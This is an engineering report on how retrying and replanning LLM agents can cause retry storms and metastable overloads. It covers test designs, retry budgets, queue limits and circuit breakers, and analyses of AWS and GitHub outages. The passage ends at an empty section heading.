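No published study appears to have put live, replanning agents through an overload and observed whether the service they depended on recovered. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the danger. A tool slows down, tasks time out, and callers eventually retry whole tasks until the fleet "spends its capacity on demand that its own policies manufactured". But it relies on Google's advice to engineers for evidence, and warns that none of Google's thresholds carry over to agents.

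Several tools test agents by injecting faults, but the tester decides how often those faults occur. *AgentCheck* (2026) changes the response that a tool returns. AgentChaos changes the model's responses, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies configurable fault profiles. An injected fault does not become more frequent when agents retry, so it cannot sustain a retry storm. A tester could still use these tools to get a missing measurement, by making a tool time out ten times in a row and counting how many calls each model makes before it stops.

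Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real overload in *HiveMind*. They ran 11 Claude Code agents at once through a single proxy and account, and three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. They then simulated up to 50 agents sharing a rate-limited service. With ten or more agents and no coordination, 72 to 100 per cent of the agents failed. The simulated agents stopped at the first error they could not recover from, so although the failures caused a serious loss of work, each one reduced the load instead of adding to it as in a retry storm.

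The closest experiment with live agents is in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Sixteen agents each had four rounds to get one job done by one of two simulated services. Service B could do two jobs a round, and Service A could do six after being down for two rounds. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable after A had recovered. Agents could retry refused requests in the next round. There was no queue, and refused requests used no capacity, so a retry storm could not form.

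The experiment does show that agents can move together back and forth between two interchangeable services, at least in a simulation. In one version, both services, A and B, worked throughout, and the agents could see how many requests each had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, all 16 agents first chose A. The ten that A refused then all switched to B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. When the counts were hidden, refused agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

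Agents also left a recovered service idle. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents had no request counts, no group tried A in the rounds when it was working but the report listed it as down. They missed 74 per cent of their deadlines, compared with 20 per cent when they had the counts. A 69-word explanation that A might recover had a similar effect on Luna, cutting missed deadlines from 61 to 7 per cent. An operator who sees load fall after an outage should check whether the agents have recovered or stopped trying to use the service.

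In another version, nine agents learned that A was working again. A could take six of their jobs and B could take two. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A and completed about six of a possible eight jobs. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average from 6 completed jobs to 7.25. Giving a whole group the same number lowered the average to 5.1. A test that gives every agent the same prompt may therefore produce more crowding than a real population whose prompts differ.

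A full test would let live agents use a tool with a real queue and a fixed capacity. The tester should run a private copy of the tool, because a successful test would otherwise take the service away from other people. Three versions of each run would separate the effects of retries from those of replanning:

- The harness ends a task at the first failed call.
- The harness retries by its fixed rule and then ends the task.
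- The harness retries by the same rule and then passes the error to the model.

Tasks that end early also remove load, as they did in the HiveMind simulation, so the tester should keep starting new tasks at the same rate in all three versions, as users or a scheduler would.

A test can use fewer agents than production if the tool's capacity is reduced in proportion, but each agent must be able to make as many calls at once as it can in production. In the worked example, 140 agents that each call the tool every 20 seconds produce the normal load of 7 calls a second. If each agent waits for its answer before calling again, at most 140 calls can be outstanding, and it takes 600 to cause timeouts through queueing alone. If each agent can have five sub-agents calling the tool at once, up to 700 calls can be outstanding, and a test without sub-agents would miss that risk.

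The records have to connect each failure with what the agent did next:

- for every attempt, the task and call it belongs to, when the service started and finished it, and whether the client was still waiting
- the exact error text, and whether the model then repeated the call, reworded it, used another tool, started a sub-agent, waited or stopped
- the load on every service the agents could switch to, including the model server
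- the number of active agents and sub-agents
- tasks completed, and actions carried out twice

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that already collects some of this data. It records model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and lines up a normal run with a disturbed one, but users have to compare the two themselves.

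A tester cannot always tell which calls a failure caused, because an agent might have made some of them anyway. The tester can still get a usable estimate of the load multiplier by dividing the attempts per task during the overload by the attempts per task at normal load, if the tasks are similar and unfinished ones are counted separately.

If the service recovers in the first two versions but not in the third, replanning keeps it overloaded. If it stays overloaded in the second version but recovers in the third, the models put less load on it than the retry rule does. Spending caps and step limits could also end an overload, so the tester should set them to their production values and record when agents reach them.

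A run with 200 agents counts as one observation, because the agents all affect the same queue. Ezaki and colleagues likewise treated each group as one observation, and ran 12 or 24 groups per comparison. They also found that the same model can behave differently on different dates. With identical prompts, the share of Luna's requests that went to A ranged from 27 to 52 per cent across sets of runs. A tester should therefore alternate the three versions on the same day and repeat the test when the provider updates the model.

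## Choosing limits on retries and load

If a service fails an overload test, its operator can reduce the number of attempts that reach it, shorten its queue, or both. Most of the controls for doing this predate agents, and large companies have used several of them for years. Agents complicate them because many of these controls count retries, and a model that replans sends new calls that software doesn't count as retries.

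### At the client

*Jitter* makes part of the wait in exponential backoff random, so that clients that failed together don't all return together. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the rule in the company's client libraries:

wait = random number from 0 to 1 × the smaller of 20 seconds and (base × 2ⁿ)

Here *n* is zero for the first retry and goes up by one with each retry after that. The base is 50 milliseconds after an ordinary fault and one second when the service has refused a client for sending requests too fast. The libraries make three attempts by default. AWS made these settings standard on 10 November 2026, though not yet in every programming language.

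Jitter is rare in ordinary code. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* searched 200 popular Python projects and found 113 retry settings meant for production. Only one randomised the wait between retries, and 35 had no wait.

The random waits also have to be long enough for the service. In an AWS example, 1,000 clients spread their first retries over 50 milliseconds. That is still 20,000 retries a second, far too many for a language-model server that completes three requests a second. For 1,000 agents to return without forming a new queue, the spread in seconds should be at least 1,000 divided by the service's spare capacity in calls per second. A service with room for 20 extra calls a second needs a spread of at least 50 seconds.

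Backoff delays load without removing it. Suppose 700 new calls arrive each second and every one fails once. If clients wait ten seconds before retrying, the load stays at 700 calls per second for ten seconds longer, then doubles as the retries join the new calls. Brooker (2022) argues that backoff is a good policy only for small numbers of clients that make one call after another, because waiting to retry also delays their next new call. An agent waiting for a tool is a client of this kind, so backoff should help more with agents than with visitors to a website. It helps less when users keep starting new tasks or sub-agents keep making calls. A long wait can also give the queue time to drain before the retries arrive, which is probably why exponential backoff prevented the storm in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model. The harness has to do the waiting, because a model can't wait without a timer.

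Retries at several layers multiply, so the next decision is which layer should retry. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends retrying at a single layer, but advice differs on which one. O'Reilly's *Handling Overload*, a chapter from Google's book on running large services, recommends the layer directly above the one that refused the request. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) suggests at most one retry for services low in the stack, with any further retries handled by services higher up. However, retrying at the top makes the lower layers repeat work they had already finished.

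For an agent, the top layer is the user, who retries by rerunning the whole task. The harness is a better place for retries because it still has the results of earlier steps and tracks which task each call belongs to. The operator then sets the client library and the gateway to one attempt each. Any layer the operator overlooks may still retry, and nobody can switch off the model's ability to repeat a request.

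The retry budget that Zhang and Wang tested follows Google's guidance, which limits each request to three attempts. If a data centre refuses almost everything, that limit alone still lets 1,000 calls a second become nearly 3,000 attempts. Google therefore also lets a client retry only while retries make up less than 10 per cent of its requests. With this second rule, the same 1,000 calls produce about 100 retries, and the load stays near 1.1 times normal. When one call in a hundred fails, the client can retry every failure and stay far below the 10 per cent limit, so the budget takes effect only when failures are widespread.

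AWS's libraries do something similar with a *token bucket*, a store of tokens that retries use up and successes refill. The bucket holds 500 tokens. A retry uses 14 tokens after an ordinary fault and 5 after the server refuses a request because the client is sending too fast. A call that succeeds on the first attempt returns one token, and a successful retry returns the tokens it used.

*Retry Amplification* compared retry policies in a simulated chain of five services, each running at half its capacity. When 60 per cent of requests failed at three of the services, 55.4 per cent of all requests succeeded without retries. Ordinary retries, with backoff and jitter, lowered this to 41.5 per cent. With a retry budget that halved each second while failures were common, it was 54.9 per cent. The budget did not beat having no retries in any of the three scenarios. The simulator injected faults at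 set rates regardless of load, so the result shows that retries waste capacity but not that a budget can end a retry storm. Better evidence that a budget can do so comes from Zhang and Wang's test on a real server, where a 10 per cent budget at a shared proxy restored service.

When each agent has its own retry budget, the total number of retries allowed grows with the number of agents. AWS's token bucket usually belongs to one client in one program, and separate processes don't share it. A full bucket allows 35 retries after timeouts. An agent in its own process could therefore make 53 attempts, including first attempts, before the bucket blocked a retry. This would take 53 minutes if each attempt timed out after 60 seconds. A thousand such agents would have enough tokens for 35,000 retries.

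Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, found the same weakness in a simulation that divided a fixed amount of traffic among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. With more clients, each one emptied its token bucket more slowly, until they behaved almost as if they had no retry limit.

Google's clients can also hold back first attempts. Each client compares the requests it has made in the last two minutes with the number the service accepted. Once it has made more than twice as many as the service accepted, it drops new ones itself, with this probability:

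(requests − 2 × accepted) ÷ (requests + 1)

A client that has had 20 of 100 requests accepted drops about 59 per cent of new ones. Dropping requests this way would also limit the calls a model makes after replanning. According to the O'Reilly chapter, the method may work poorly for clients that send requests only occasionally. An agent that calls a tool every 30 seconds has only four requests in its two-minute record, while a gateway shared by all the agents would have thousands.

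### Between services

Retry budgets multiply across layers, just as retries do. Uber's engineers gave an example in September 2026 in which a service fails three steps down a chain. If every service above it retries once, the failing service receives eight times its normal load. With a 10 per cent budget at every step, it receives 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.33 times its normal load. If only the service directly above it retries, within the same budget, it receives 1.1 times its normal load. An agent's call can pass through six layers, and six such budgets would allow up to 77 per cent more load.

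Finding where an error began is hard because a caller usually can't tell whether the service it called caused the error or passed it on. Uber built *error ownership* into the infrastructure its services share. A service claims only the errors it caused, and callers retry only claimed errors. According to Uber's *Driving innovation at scale*, this stopped an estimated 9.5 million needless requests during an outage in November 2025. It also reduced the reach of the average retry storm from 20 services to two. Few of the controls here have production figures, but these are Uber's own estimates, and the company could not rerun the outage without error ownership for comparison.

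In a population of agents, a model's summary can omit the claim. A sub-agent may report to its parent that "the search did not work", and the parent may then start a replacement without knowing that the fault lies three services away. The harness should therefore pass the claim along with the text. Any such scheme also needs a rule for timeouts, because a caller that gets no answer doesn't receive the claim.

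*It's Time to Retry*, a paper by Zhang, Steduto and colleagues due to appear in 2027, describes Arolla, a system that limits the retries of all callers together. In Zhang and Wang's summary, a proxy admits retries from a token bucket and tightens the limit as the service behind it gets worse. If the bucket allows five retries a second, retries add at most five attempts a second, whether there are 1,000 agents or 10,000. However, the proxy can limit only the calls it identifies as retries, so it would let a replanned call through as new. One badly behaved agent could also use up everyone's retries, which is a reason to keep a limit for each task as well.

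*RetryGuard* (2025) instead adjusts the retry rule separately for each service, using a model of how retries affect rejections, delays and costs. It also warns that when a platform automatically adds machines to handle repeated requests, the service may stay up while the retry storm runs up a large bill.

A *circuit breaker* stops calls to a service once too many of them fail, and tries again after a pause. In the *Retry Amplification* simulations, a breaker that tripped when half the requests failed and then blocked calls for 30 seconds kept the load within 3 per cent of normal. AWS's engineers are wary of breakers because, in their experience, a system that switches abruptly between two ways of working is hard to test and can take much longer to recover. In Brooker's simulation, each client judged the failure rate from its own few calls. With 100 clients, the breakers therefore began to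 trip at about half the intended rate, and with 1,000 they cut off even more retries that would have been useful.

Sharing the breaker's state among all agents solves that problem. *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures*, part of AWS's guidance for agentic systems, recommends one limit on retries within each agent's run and another across all runs. A fast database counts the retries from all runs, and the platform rejects further retries once the count reaches the shared limit. AWS warns against assuming that a limit on each run protects the whole system. The guidance reports no test of this arrangement.

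Although AWS calls this a circuit breaker, it is closer to Arolla's shared bucket, because it counts retries and still lets first attempts through. In the same guidance, AWS advises designers to respond to failures by switching tools or rewriting the prompt, but the counter won't include the resulting calls unless the harness reports them. The database is also another service that can fail, and if the harness can't reach it, the safe default is not to retry.

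### At the service

A service that many teams use can't rely on every client to behave, so it also needs to refuse work, mainly by limiting the length of its queue. Zhang and Wang's server recovered with a limit of about 36 seconds of work against a deadline of 120 seconds, while a limit equal to the full deadline was unreliable. A quarter to a third of the deadline is therefore a reasonable starting limit.

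Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, refuses new requests in a similar way. Raichura and colleagues described the method at the SOSP conference in 2026. According to Zhang and Wang's summary of that paper, Bedrock stops accepting requests for a queue when the queue has passed a set length and the machines behind it keep refusing work. This is meant to keep waits within what callers will tolerate and to prevent load from retries. Requiring both conditions presumably stops a short burst of requests from closing the queue.

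According to the O'Reilly chapter, refusing a simple lookup can take almost as much work as answering it, so a server can become overloaded just by refusing requests. Load shedding therefore suits language-model servers, where a refusal avoids a great deal of computation, better than it suits tools that need very little computation per request.

With agents, a quick refusal can also speed up the retry loop, because the model may call again within seconds. AWS's libraries already handle a similar problem with programs that repeatedly ask a queue for work. When the token bucket is empty, the library waits before returning the error so that the program doesn't ask again at once. A harness should also wait before it returns a refusal to the model.

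The service must also choose which requests to refuse. Google gives each request one of four levels of importance, and an overloaded server refuses the lowest levels first. If handling one request requires others, those requests automatically get the same level. Sub-agents should inherit their task's level in the same way, so that the service refuses requests from overnight research before requests from a task that a person is waiting on.

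Red Hat (2026) describes priority levels in llm-d, software that distributes requests among model servers. Each level has a ceiling on server load, and when load reaches it, requests at that level and below wait in the queue. Holding a request is less disruptive than refusing it, but the wait counts against the client's deadline, so the queue needs a limit.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues recommend serving first attempts before retries, while Google deliberately treats the two alike. The difference comes from how much of the system is overloaded. When only a few servers in a large group are busy, a retry can quickly reach a free one and help spread the load. If all the servers are overloaded, retries only take capacity from new calls.

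Google's servers estimate whether other servers are overloaded too. Clients number each attempt at a request, and each server keeps a record of recent numbers. If many requests are retries, the other servers are probably overloaded, so the server answers "overloaded; don't retry". Replanning would make this method unreliable, because every replanned call arrives as a first attempt and the record would show few retries even during a storm.

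Operators who use an outside provider can't change its queue, but they can limit what they send to it. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler for clients that can't see the provider's internal state. It uses a rough prediction of each answer's length to decide whether to send, hold or reject the request. Hivenet's *Admission control* describes a router that limits the work in progress by tokens, so that a long prompt counts for more than a short one. The router also limits how many agents can work at once. *Uber’s Rate Limiting System* (Jiang, Gutal and Sheth, 2026) describes limits that Uber sets for each caller or type of request without changing the services' code. Limits per caller stop one team's agents from using up another team's share.

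### Limits on the agents themselves

The most dependable limit on agents is a cap on outstanding calls, because it applies regardless of the model's output. The total should stay well below capacity times deadline, and each agent's share should cover its whole task, including calls by sub-agents. Otherwise, an agent that may make four calls at once and start five sub-agents with the same allowance can have 24 calls outstanding.

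A cap on replans limits how many new approaches a task may try after failures. It is harder to enforce, because a call alone doesn't show why the model made it. After a call fails, the harness can instead count every call the task makes to that service as a retry, until one succeeds. A reworded query then counts toward the same limit as an exact repeat.

The model may also avoid the limit by switching to another tool, which could overload that tool. The rule should therefore count tools that can replace one another as one service. This requires listing them in advance, but an agent that can write code or browse the web may find a substitute that isn't on the list.

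The retry allowance should belong to the task, and a sub-agent should draw on what is left of it instead of getting its own. Pan argues in *Retry Budgets for LLM Agents* for counting tokens instead of attempts, because an agent that tries again usually resends the whole conversation. By that measure, a retry with a 50,000-token history counts 25 times as much as one with 2,000. Pan estimates that a five-step agent uses more than twice its normal number of tokens if a fifth of the steps fail, and recommends checking the budget inside the agent's loop, where the extra tokens are used. Tokens are the right unit for limiting a model server's load or a bill, but a search service's limit should still count calls, because the length of the conversation doesn't affect its load.

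Pan also describes a July 2025 user report about the coding agent Claude Code. One session used 1.67 billion tokens in five hours and continued despite 253 usage-limit errors. A harness that ended the task after a few such errors would have avoided most of that token use.

Pan argues in *The Retry Budget Your Agent Learned to Plan Against* that a limit inside the harness can itself change behaviour. If the harness quietly absorbs failures, the agent may start to treat failed calls as a way to experiment without penalty. This is a practitioner's untested opinion. Pan also says that retry rates climb over months but that the learning happens within a single session. Such learning could not explain a rise over months unless something carried over between sessions.

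A budget for each task, like a bucket for each client, sets no limit on the combined rate of extra attempts. If 1,000 tasks each make five extra attempts within the same minute, the service receives an average of 83 extra attempts a second. Task budgets limit how long a storm can last, provided new tasks don't keep arriving, but only a shared budget limits the combined rate.

Clear error messages are easy to add to these limits and can stop a model from repeating a call. During an overload, the message could state that the service is overloaded, that the model should not repeat the call or look for a substitute, and that the harness will resume the task later. The model may still abandon the task, as most did when given Xu and Wu's message to wait. It is safer for the harness to pause the task without involving the model, and to send a message only when the task has to change or stop. The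 harness still needs limits whatever the message says, because models respond differently and an update can change how a model responds.

For actions that change something, the harness also needs to give each call a stable identifier so that the service can recognize repeats. AWS's engineers consider a call with side effects unsafe to retry unless the service guarantees that repeats take effect only once. The harness should create the identifier when the model first requests the action, send it with every attempt and pass it on to any replacement sub-agent. The model shouldn't choose the identifier, because models sometimes pick the wrong one.

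Identifiers are harder to use when agents reword their retries. According to Zhang and Wang, llm-d has an optional mode that matches a repeated request to earlier work by its identifier alone, even if the content has changed. This prevents duplicate work, but the answer may be out of date. For payments or messages, the service should refuse a known identifier that arrives with different content. The harness should also check what the first attempt did before it allows a new action.

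### A set of limits for 1,000 agents

Suppose 1,000 agents share a search service that can complete 50 calls a second, and each call has a deadline of 30 seconds. Each agent makes four calls at once and then does other work for two minutes. Together they make about 33 calls a second, or two thirds of capacity.

If the client library and the harness each try three times, one call can make nine attempts. When every attempt times out, each agent sends 36 attempts in 390 seconds, spending 270 seconds waiting and 120 on other work. The population then sends 92 attempts a second, so a long enough outage could leave the service stuck in overload.

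With only two attempts per call, the figure falls to 44 a second, just below capacity. But if the model replaces each failed call with one new call, which also gets two attempts, it rises to 67. A retry limit that seems safe can therefore be unsafe when agents replan. The following limits also cover the calls that replanning adds.

| Limit | Setting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Active agents | 1,000, with new tasks waiting for a place | Calculated |
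| Calls outstanding per task, including sub-agents | 4 | Calculated |
| Attempts by the client library and gateway | 1 each | Recommended by Google and AWS |
| Retries and replanned calls, all agents together | 5 a second, after random waits | Tested as a share of exact retries, but not with replanning |
| Retries and replanned calls per task | 6, then the task stops or a person takes over | Recommended by AWS, which sets no number |
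| Calls waiting or running in the service | 500, with quick refusal of the rest | Tested with a similar limit |
| Identifier for each action | Created by the harness and reused | Tested in simulated services |

The harness uses the rule described above to count calls made after a failure, including calls to substitute services. When the shared allowance is used up, the harness pauses the task without calling the model.

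During an outage, the service receives at most 33 first attempts and 5 retries a second, which is 76 per cent of its capacity. The load then drops towards five calls a second as more tasks have a call fail and wait their turn to retry. Each of the 1,000 tasks gets a turn about every 200 seconds, so tasks start to run out of their six turns after roughly 20 minutes.

Once the service works again, five agents a second succeed and return to normal, so all of them recover in a little over three minutes. Each also repeats its other three failed calls, so the load peaks at around 40 calls a second, still below capacity. If all 1,000 agents send their four calls at once, the service accepts 500 and refuses 3,500. The accepted calls wait no more than ten seconds, and the agents with refused calls restart at the same rate of five a second.

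The agents share a retry allowance set at a tenth of the service's capacity. If it were a tenth of first attempts instead, the agents could stay stuck after the service had recovered, because with nearly every task paused, almost no first attempts would arrive and almost no retries would be allowed. The allowance of five retries a second also covers ordinary faults in up to 15 per cent of calls.

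Nobody has tested this combination, and its weakest part is the rule that recognises replanned calls. An operator can test the rule by blocking a private copy of the service for ten minutes while live agents work. If calls to the service and its listed substitutes stay well above five a second after the first few minutes, some are going uncounted. Traffic to unlisted services would show whether the agents are using other substitutes.

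## Recognising and ending a failure in progress

Repairing the original fault, which is how engineers usually try to end an outage, isn't enough to end a metastable failure. When DynamoDB, an AWS database, failed in October 2025, AWS's engineers restored it in under three hours, but one of the systems that relied on it stayed down until they cut that system's load and emptied its queues.

### AWS, October 2025

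AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the start of the disruption to 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Two copies of a program that maintains DynamoDB's network addresses interfered with each other and left the record for northern Virginia empty, so other programs could no longer find the database. Engineers restored the record at 2:25 a.m.

One of those programs manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server and renews it by checking on the server every few minutes. The checks need DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. Existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on servers without a lease.

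When the database came back, the lease manager tried to renew leases across the region. There were so many servers that its attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The engineers had no established procedure for it. They tried several measures, and at 4:14 a.m. they began throttling incoming work and restarting selected machines running the lease manager. The restarts emptied the queues, attempts began to finish in time, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

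This closely fits the definition of a metastable failure. The trigger ended at 2:25, but the lease manager remained stuck for almost two more hours, and AWS describes the loop that kept it stuck. AWS hasn't published queue lengths, so an outsider can't rule out that the queue would eventually have cleared by itself.

The number of servers was limited and each needed only one lease, so this was closer to a closed loop than an open one. In normal operation the checks are presumably spread over several minutes. After the outage, a large part of the fleet needed a lease at once, and the manager could not complete them all before the attempts timed out. A thousand agents that all resume when a tool comes back could overload it in the same way.

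Later parts of the outage look similar but fit the pattern of a metastable failure less well. Once virtual machines could start again, another system that sends them their network settings had hours of delayed work to get through, and it ran slowly from 6:21 until 10:36 a.m. AWS describes no feedback loop here, so a slowly draining queue is the simpler explanation.

The load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, did have a loop. New machines went into service before their network settings arrived, so they alternately failed and passed health checks. The changing results overloaded the health-check system, and its delays set off an automatic failover that took working machines out of service. At 9:36 engineers switched off the failover, and the connection errors stopped. But network settings, the original trigger, kept arriving late for another hour, so nobody can tell whether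 the loop would have continued after the trigger was gone.

### GitHub, August 2026

GitHub, where many developers store and review code, had two long outages in August 2026. The first was in GitHub Actions, which runs tests and other jobs when someone changes code. The machines that run these jobs are called runners.

GitHub (2026) traces the outage of 6 August to a routine deployment. Replacing the running copies of a service briefly reduced capacity at one site, so traffic moved to other sites and overloaded them too. Services crashed one after another. Engineers rolled the deployment back, which confirmed that its contents were not at fault but did not end the failure. A rollback normally replaces the running copies again, so it may have reduced capacity a second time, though GitHub doesn't mention this.

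IncidentHub's *The August 6, 2026 GitHub Actions Outage* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from GitHub's status page. At the peak, 71 per cent of runs hit infrastructure failures. The core services recovered at 17:00 UTC, after engineers had added capacity and throttled incoming events, but the queues did not drain until about midnight. A bug sent runners jobs that GitHub had already revoked, and they kept retrying those jobs instead of taking valid ones.

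GitHub calls the result a "self-amplifying backlog" but does not explain how it amplified itself. It would be a metastable failure if the stuck runners caused more jobs to go stale, for instance because users cancelled jobs that had waited too long. But a runner stuck on an invalid job might stay stuck at any load. At 20:34 UTC, events were down to about 15 per cent of their normal rate, yet runners were still retrying dead jobs. The second stage was therefore at least partly an ordinary bug, since the runners recovered only after engineers deployed a fix, not when the load fell.

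The first stage is hard to classify because GitHub doesn't say when the lost capacity returned. *GitHub has another tough day* (2026), a post on Surfing Complexity, Lorin Hochstein's blog about software failures, describes the stage as a "brittle collapse", in which a system at its limit fails suddenly instead of slowing down. That description fits a metastable failure, but it also fits a service that had too little capacity for its load.

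A smaller outage from May, described in GitHub's *Incident with Actions* (2026), is a better example. A brief delay in another service made several copies of a job-assignment service fail a badly configured health check. The system removed those copies, which put more load on the others, and they ran short of memory. One regional cluster ended up "unable to self-recover". The loop worked by removing capacity, so it did not need clients to retry.

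The clearest retry storm occurred during the outage of 17 August. According to GitHub's same-day incident report (2026), traffic reached a new peak at a data centre in the central United States. A helper program that carries a service's traffic hit its limit, and the rule for adding copies was based on the main service, not the helper. The overload spread to four load balancers, logins slowed down across the site, and about a fifth of web requests failed. When engineers paused the overloaded load balancers at the same time, most services recovered quickly, by 16:36 UTC.

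The service that issues login tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, did not recover with them. Slow replies had exposed a bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, in which one failed token request could generate many more. Traffic to the token service rose from its normal 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. People using Copilot through GitHub's command-line program or app were unaffected, which also suggests that the editor was the source of the extra traffic.

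To end the storm, engineers reduced retries from GitHub's own gateway and rejected token requests at the load balancers with a 403 Forbidden response. They then let traffic back in one site at a time. The token service had fully recovered by 21:02.

GitHub calls this a retry storm, and it meets most of the definition. The original network failure had ended almost four and a half hours earlier, traffic was about ten times normal, and cutting the retries ended the overload. The token service's capacity and the number of requests it answered in time are missing. Attackers were also scraping GitHub's download pages that day, which slowed the recovery by an unknown amount.

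In its incident report, GitHub attributed the first broad recovery to pausing the load balancers, but in its monthly report it also credited blocking requests to the worst-affected internal address. According to both reports, the Copilot problems continued after that recovery and ended only once engineers had controlled the retries.

### What agents contributed

Agents probably helped to use up GitHub's spare capacity. In its report for May, GitHub (2026) says its traffic is growing rapidly, "in large part" because of AI-assisted and agentic development. In an April post quoted by DEV Community, GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, said the company had started work in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it was designing for a thirtyfold increase, mainly because agentic work had accelerated since December.

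Growth like this can make a service vulnerable without any change to its code. Monthly commits (saved sets of code changes) rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. Suppose a service's load grew at the same rate and its clients retry once, so any load below half of capacity is safe. If the service ran at 30 per cent of capacity in April, it would have reached 62 per cent by August, and a slowdown it would have survived in April could then leave it stuck in overload.

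GitHub does not separate autonomous agents' traffic from that of people using AI tools, and it sells such tools itself. Its figures therefore support a general link between AI and growth, but cannot be used to estimate the agents' share.

None of these reports describes a language model choosing to retry. The repeated work came from the lease manager, job runners, a gateway and a code editor, all of which follow fixed rules. The VS Code bug is the closest to agents because people run agents in that editor, but the retries happened in the login code, before any request reached a model. Agents may also have rerun failed jobs or pushed new commits to restart them. Status reports would not show this, because a server receives the same request whoever decided to send it.

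### Too little capacity, or a system that collapses?

In GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), Fedorov calls both August outages "capacity failures at their core". He writes that critical components did not grow before demand exceeded their capacity, and that no code or configuration change caused either outage. His post lists more than three million added processor cores and a faster move to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

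Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who has written about the overload protections he and his colleagues used at Google, calls this the wrong way to think about it. In a reply reproduced in *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026), he argues that no system has infinite capacity and that some component of a large system will always be overloaded. The root cause, he concludes, is that GitHub "collapses (rather than degrade gracefully)" when demand exceeds capacity. He recommends Google's methods, such as priority levels and throttling by clients.

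The evidence from 17 August favours Forero Cuervo. A shortage of capacity explains why the failure began, but not why the token service was receiving ten times its usual traffic hours later. To absorb that traffic through capacity alone, GitHub would have needed enough for 100,000 requests a second, when its normal load was 9,000. Fedorov has a better case for 6 August, because added capacity was part of the recovery and load shedding cannot let a service complete more work than its machines can handle.

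The two agree more on what to do. Fedorov's post also promises retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts between GitHub's services. Without these measures, new capacity would soon be used up, with commits doubling in four months.

### Did load move between model providers?

If agents switch providers when one fails, an outage at one company could overload the next. On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed within a few hours of each other, in roughly the order such a chain would produce. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives start times of about 13:23 UTC for Claude and 13:30 for Grok. OpenAI's problems began at 14:43.

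The companies' explanations don't support the idea. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and applied a fix at around 15:17. Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" affected. A shared supplier could explain why Claude and Grok failed minutes apart, but nobody has confirmed a common cause.

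The status records add little. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's record, covers 13:26 to 16:23. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows that OpenAI was investigating from 14:58 and closed the incident at 16:55. OpenAI's record names no cause and does not mention extra load. OpenAI had a second period of errors that day, and Xinhua gives no cause for that either. To show that load had moved, OpenAI would have to publish its request counts from 13:23 onwards, ideally with the share that came from customers who normally use another provider.

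Smaller shifts in traffic do happen. eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates* mentions minor traffic spikes at Gemini and Claude during another ChatGPT outage, though most rival services stayed stable. GitHub also moves load between models on purpose. On 28 May its engineers shifted Copilot traffic away from four OpenAI models that were returning errors. On 27 August, requests to the model Kimi K3 were failing, more than half of them at the peak, and Copilot's automatic setting sent its users' requests to a different model. GitHub reports no overload at the models that took over. Failures could therefore spread from one model to another as traffic moves, but no public record shows this happening.

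### Telling a stuck system from a busy one

A system with a long queue can look much the same whether it is stuck or recovering. In both cases, machines are busy, callers get errors, and the queue is full of old work. Engineers can tell which is happening by tracking a few measurements after the trigger has ended.

| Measurement | Busy but recovering | Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Shrinks at about the calculated rate | Stays level or grows |
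| Attempts per call | Near normal, or falling | Near the most that the retry rules allow |
| Age of work when the service finishes it | Falling towards the deadline | Stays near or past the deadline |
| Machines in service | Steady or rising | Falling, or swinging up and down |

The calculated rate is the service's capacity minus its normal load. The search service in the earlier example completes 50 calls a second and receives 33, so a backlog of 1,700 should clear in 100 seconds. If the backlog has barely shrunk after five minutes, something is adding work or removing capacity. The last row matters for loops like the one in May, which would not show up in a count of retries.

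Error rates alone give a late warning, because retries hide faults as long as the retries succeed. In August 2025, GitHub had unreliable connections between its load balancers and its search machines (GitHub, 2025). Retries hid the problem at first, but then queues of retries overwhelmed the load balancers, and up to 75 per cent of searches failed. An alarm on the number of attempts per call could have sounded earlier.

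Repeated announcements of success are also a warning sign. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, noticed that the status updates of 17 August alternated between announcements that the problem had been identified and reports of new errors. Presumably, engineers had repaired a real fault each time while the retry loop continued.

A failure can outlast its trigger without a feedback loop. On 20 August, a regional outage at a database provider delayed status reports from GitHub Copilot's cloud agents for almost ten hours. The backlog grew because the database was slow, and it cleared once engineers added capacity and the database recovered. The agents' tasks finished normally throughout. An orchestrating program could have caused a retry storm by mistaking late status reports for dead tasks and restarting them, but GitHub did not report this happening.

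Engineers can cut load before they know whether the system is stuck. Doing so shortens the wait either way, and if the system is stuck, every minute of delay adds work.

### Cutting the load

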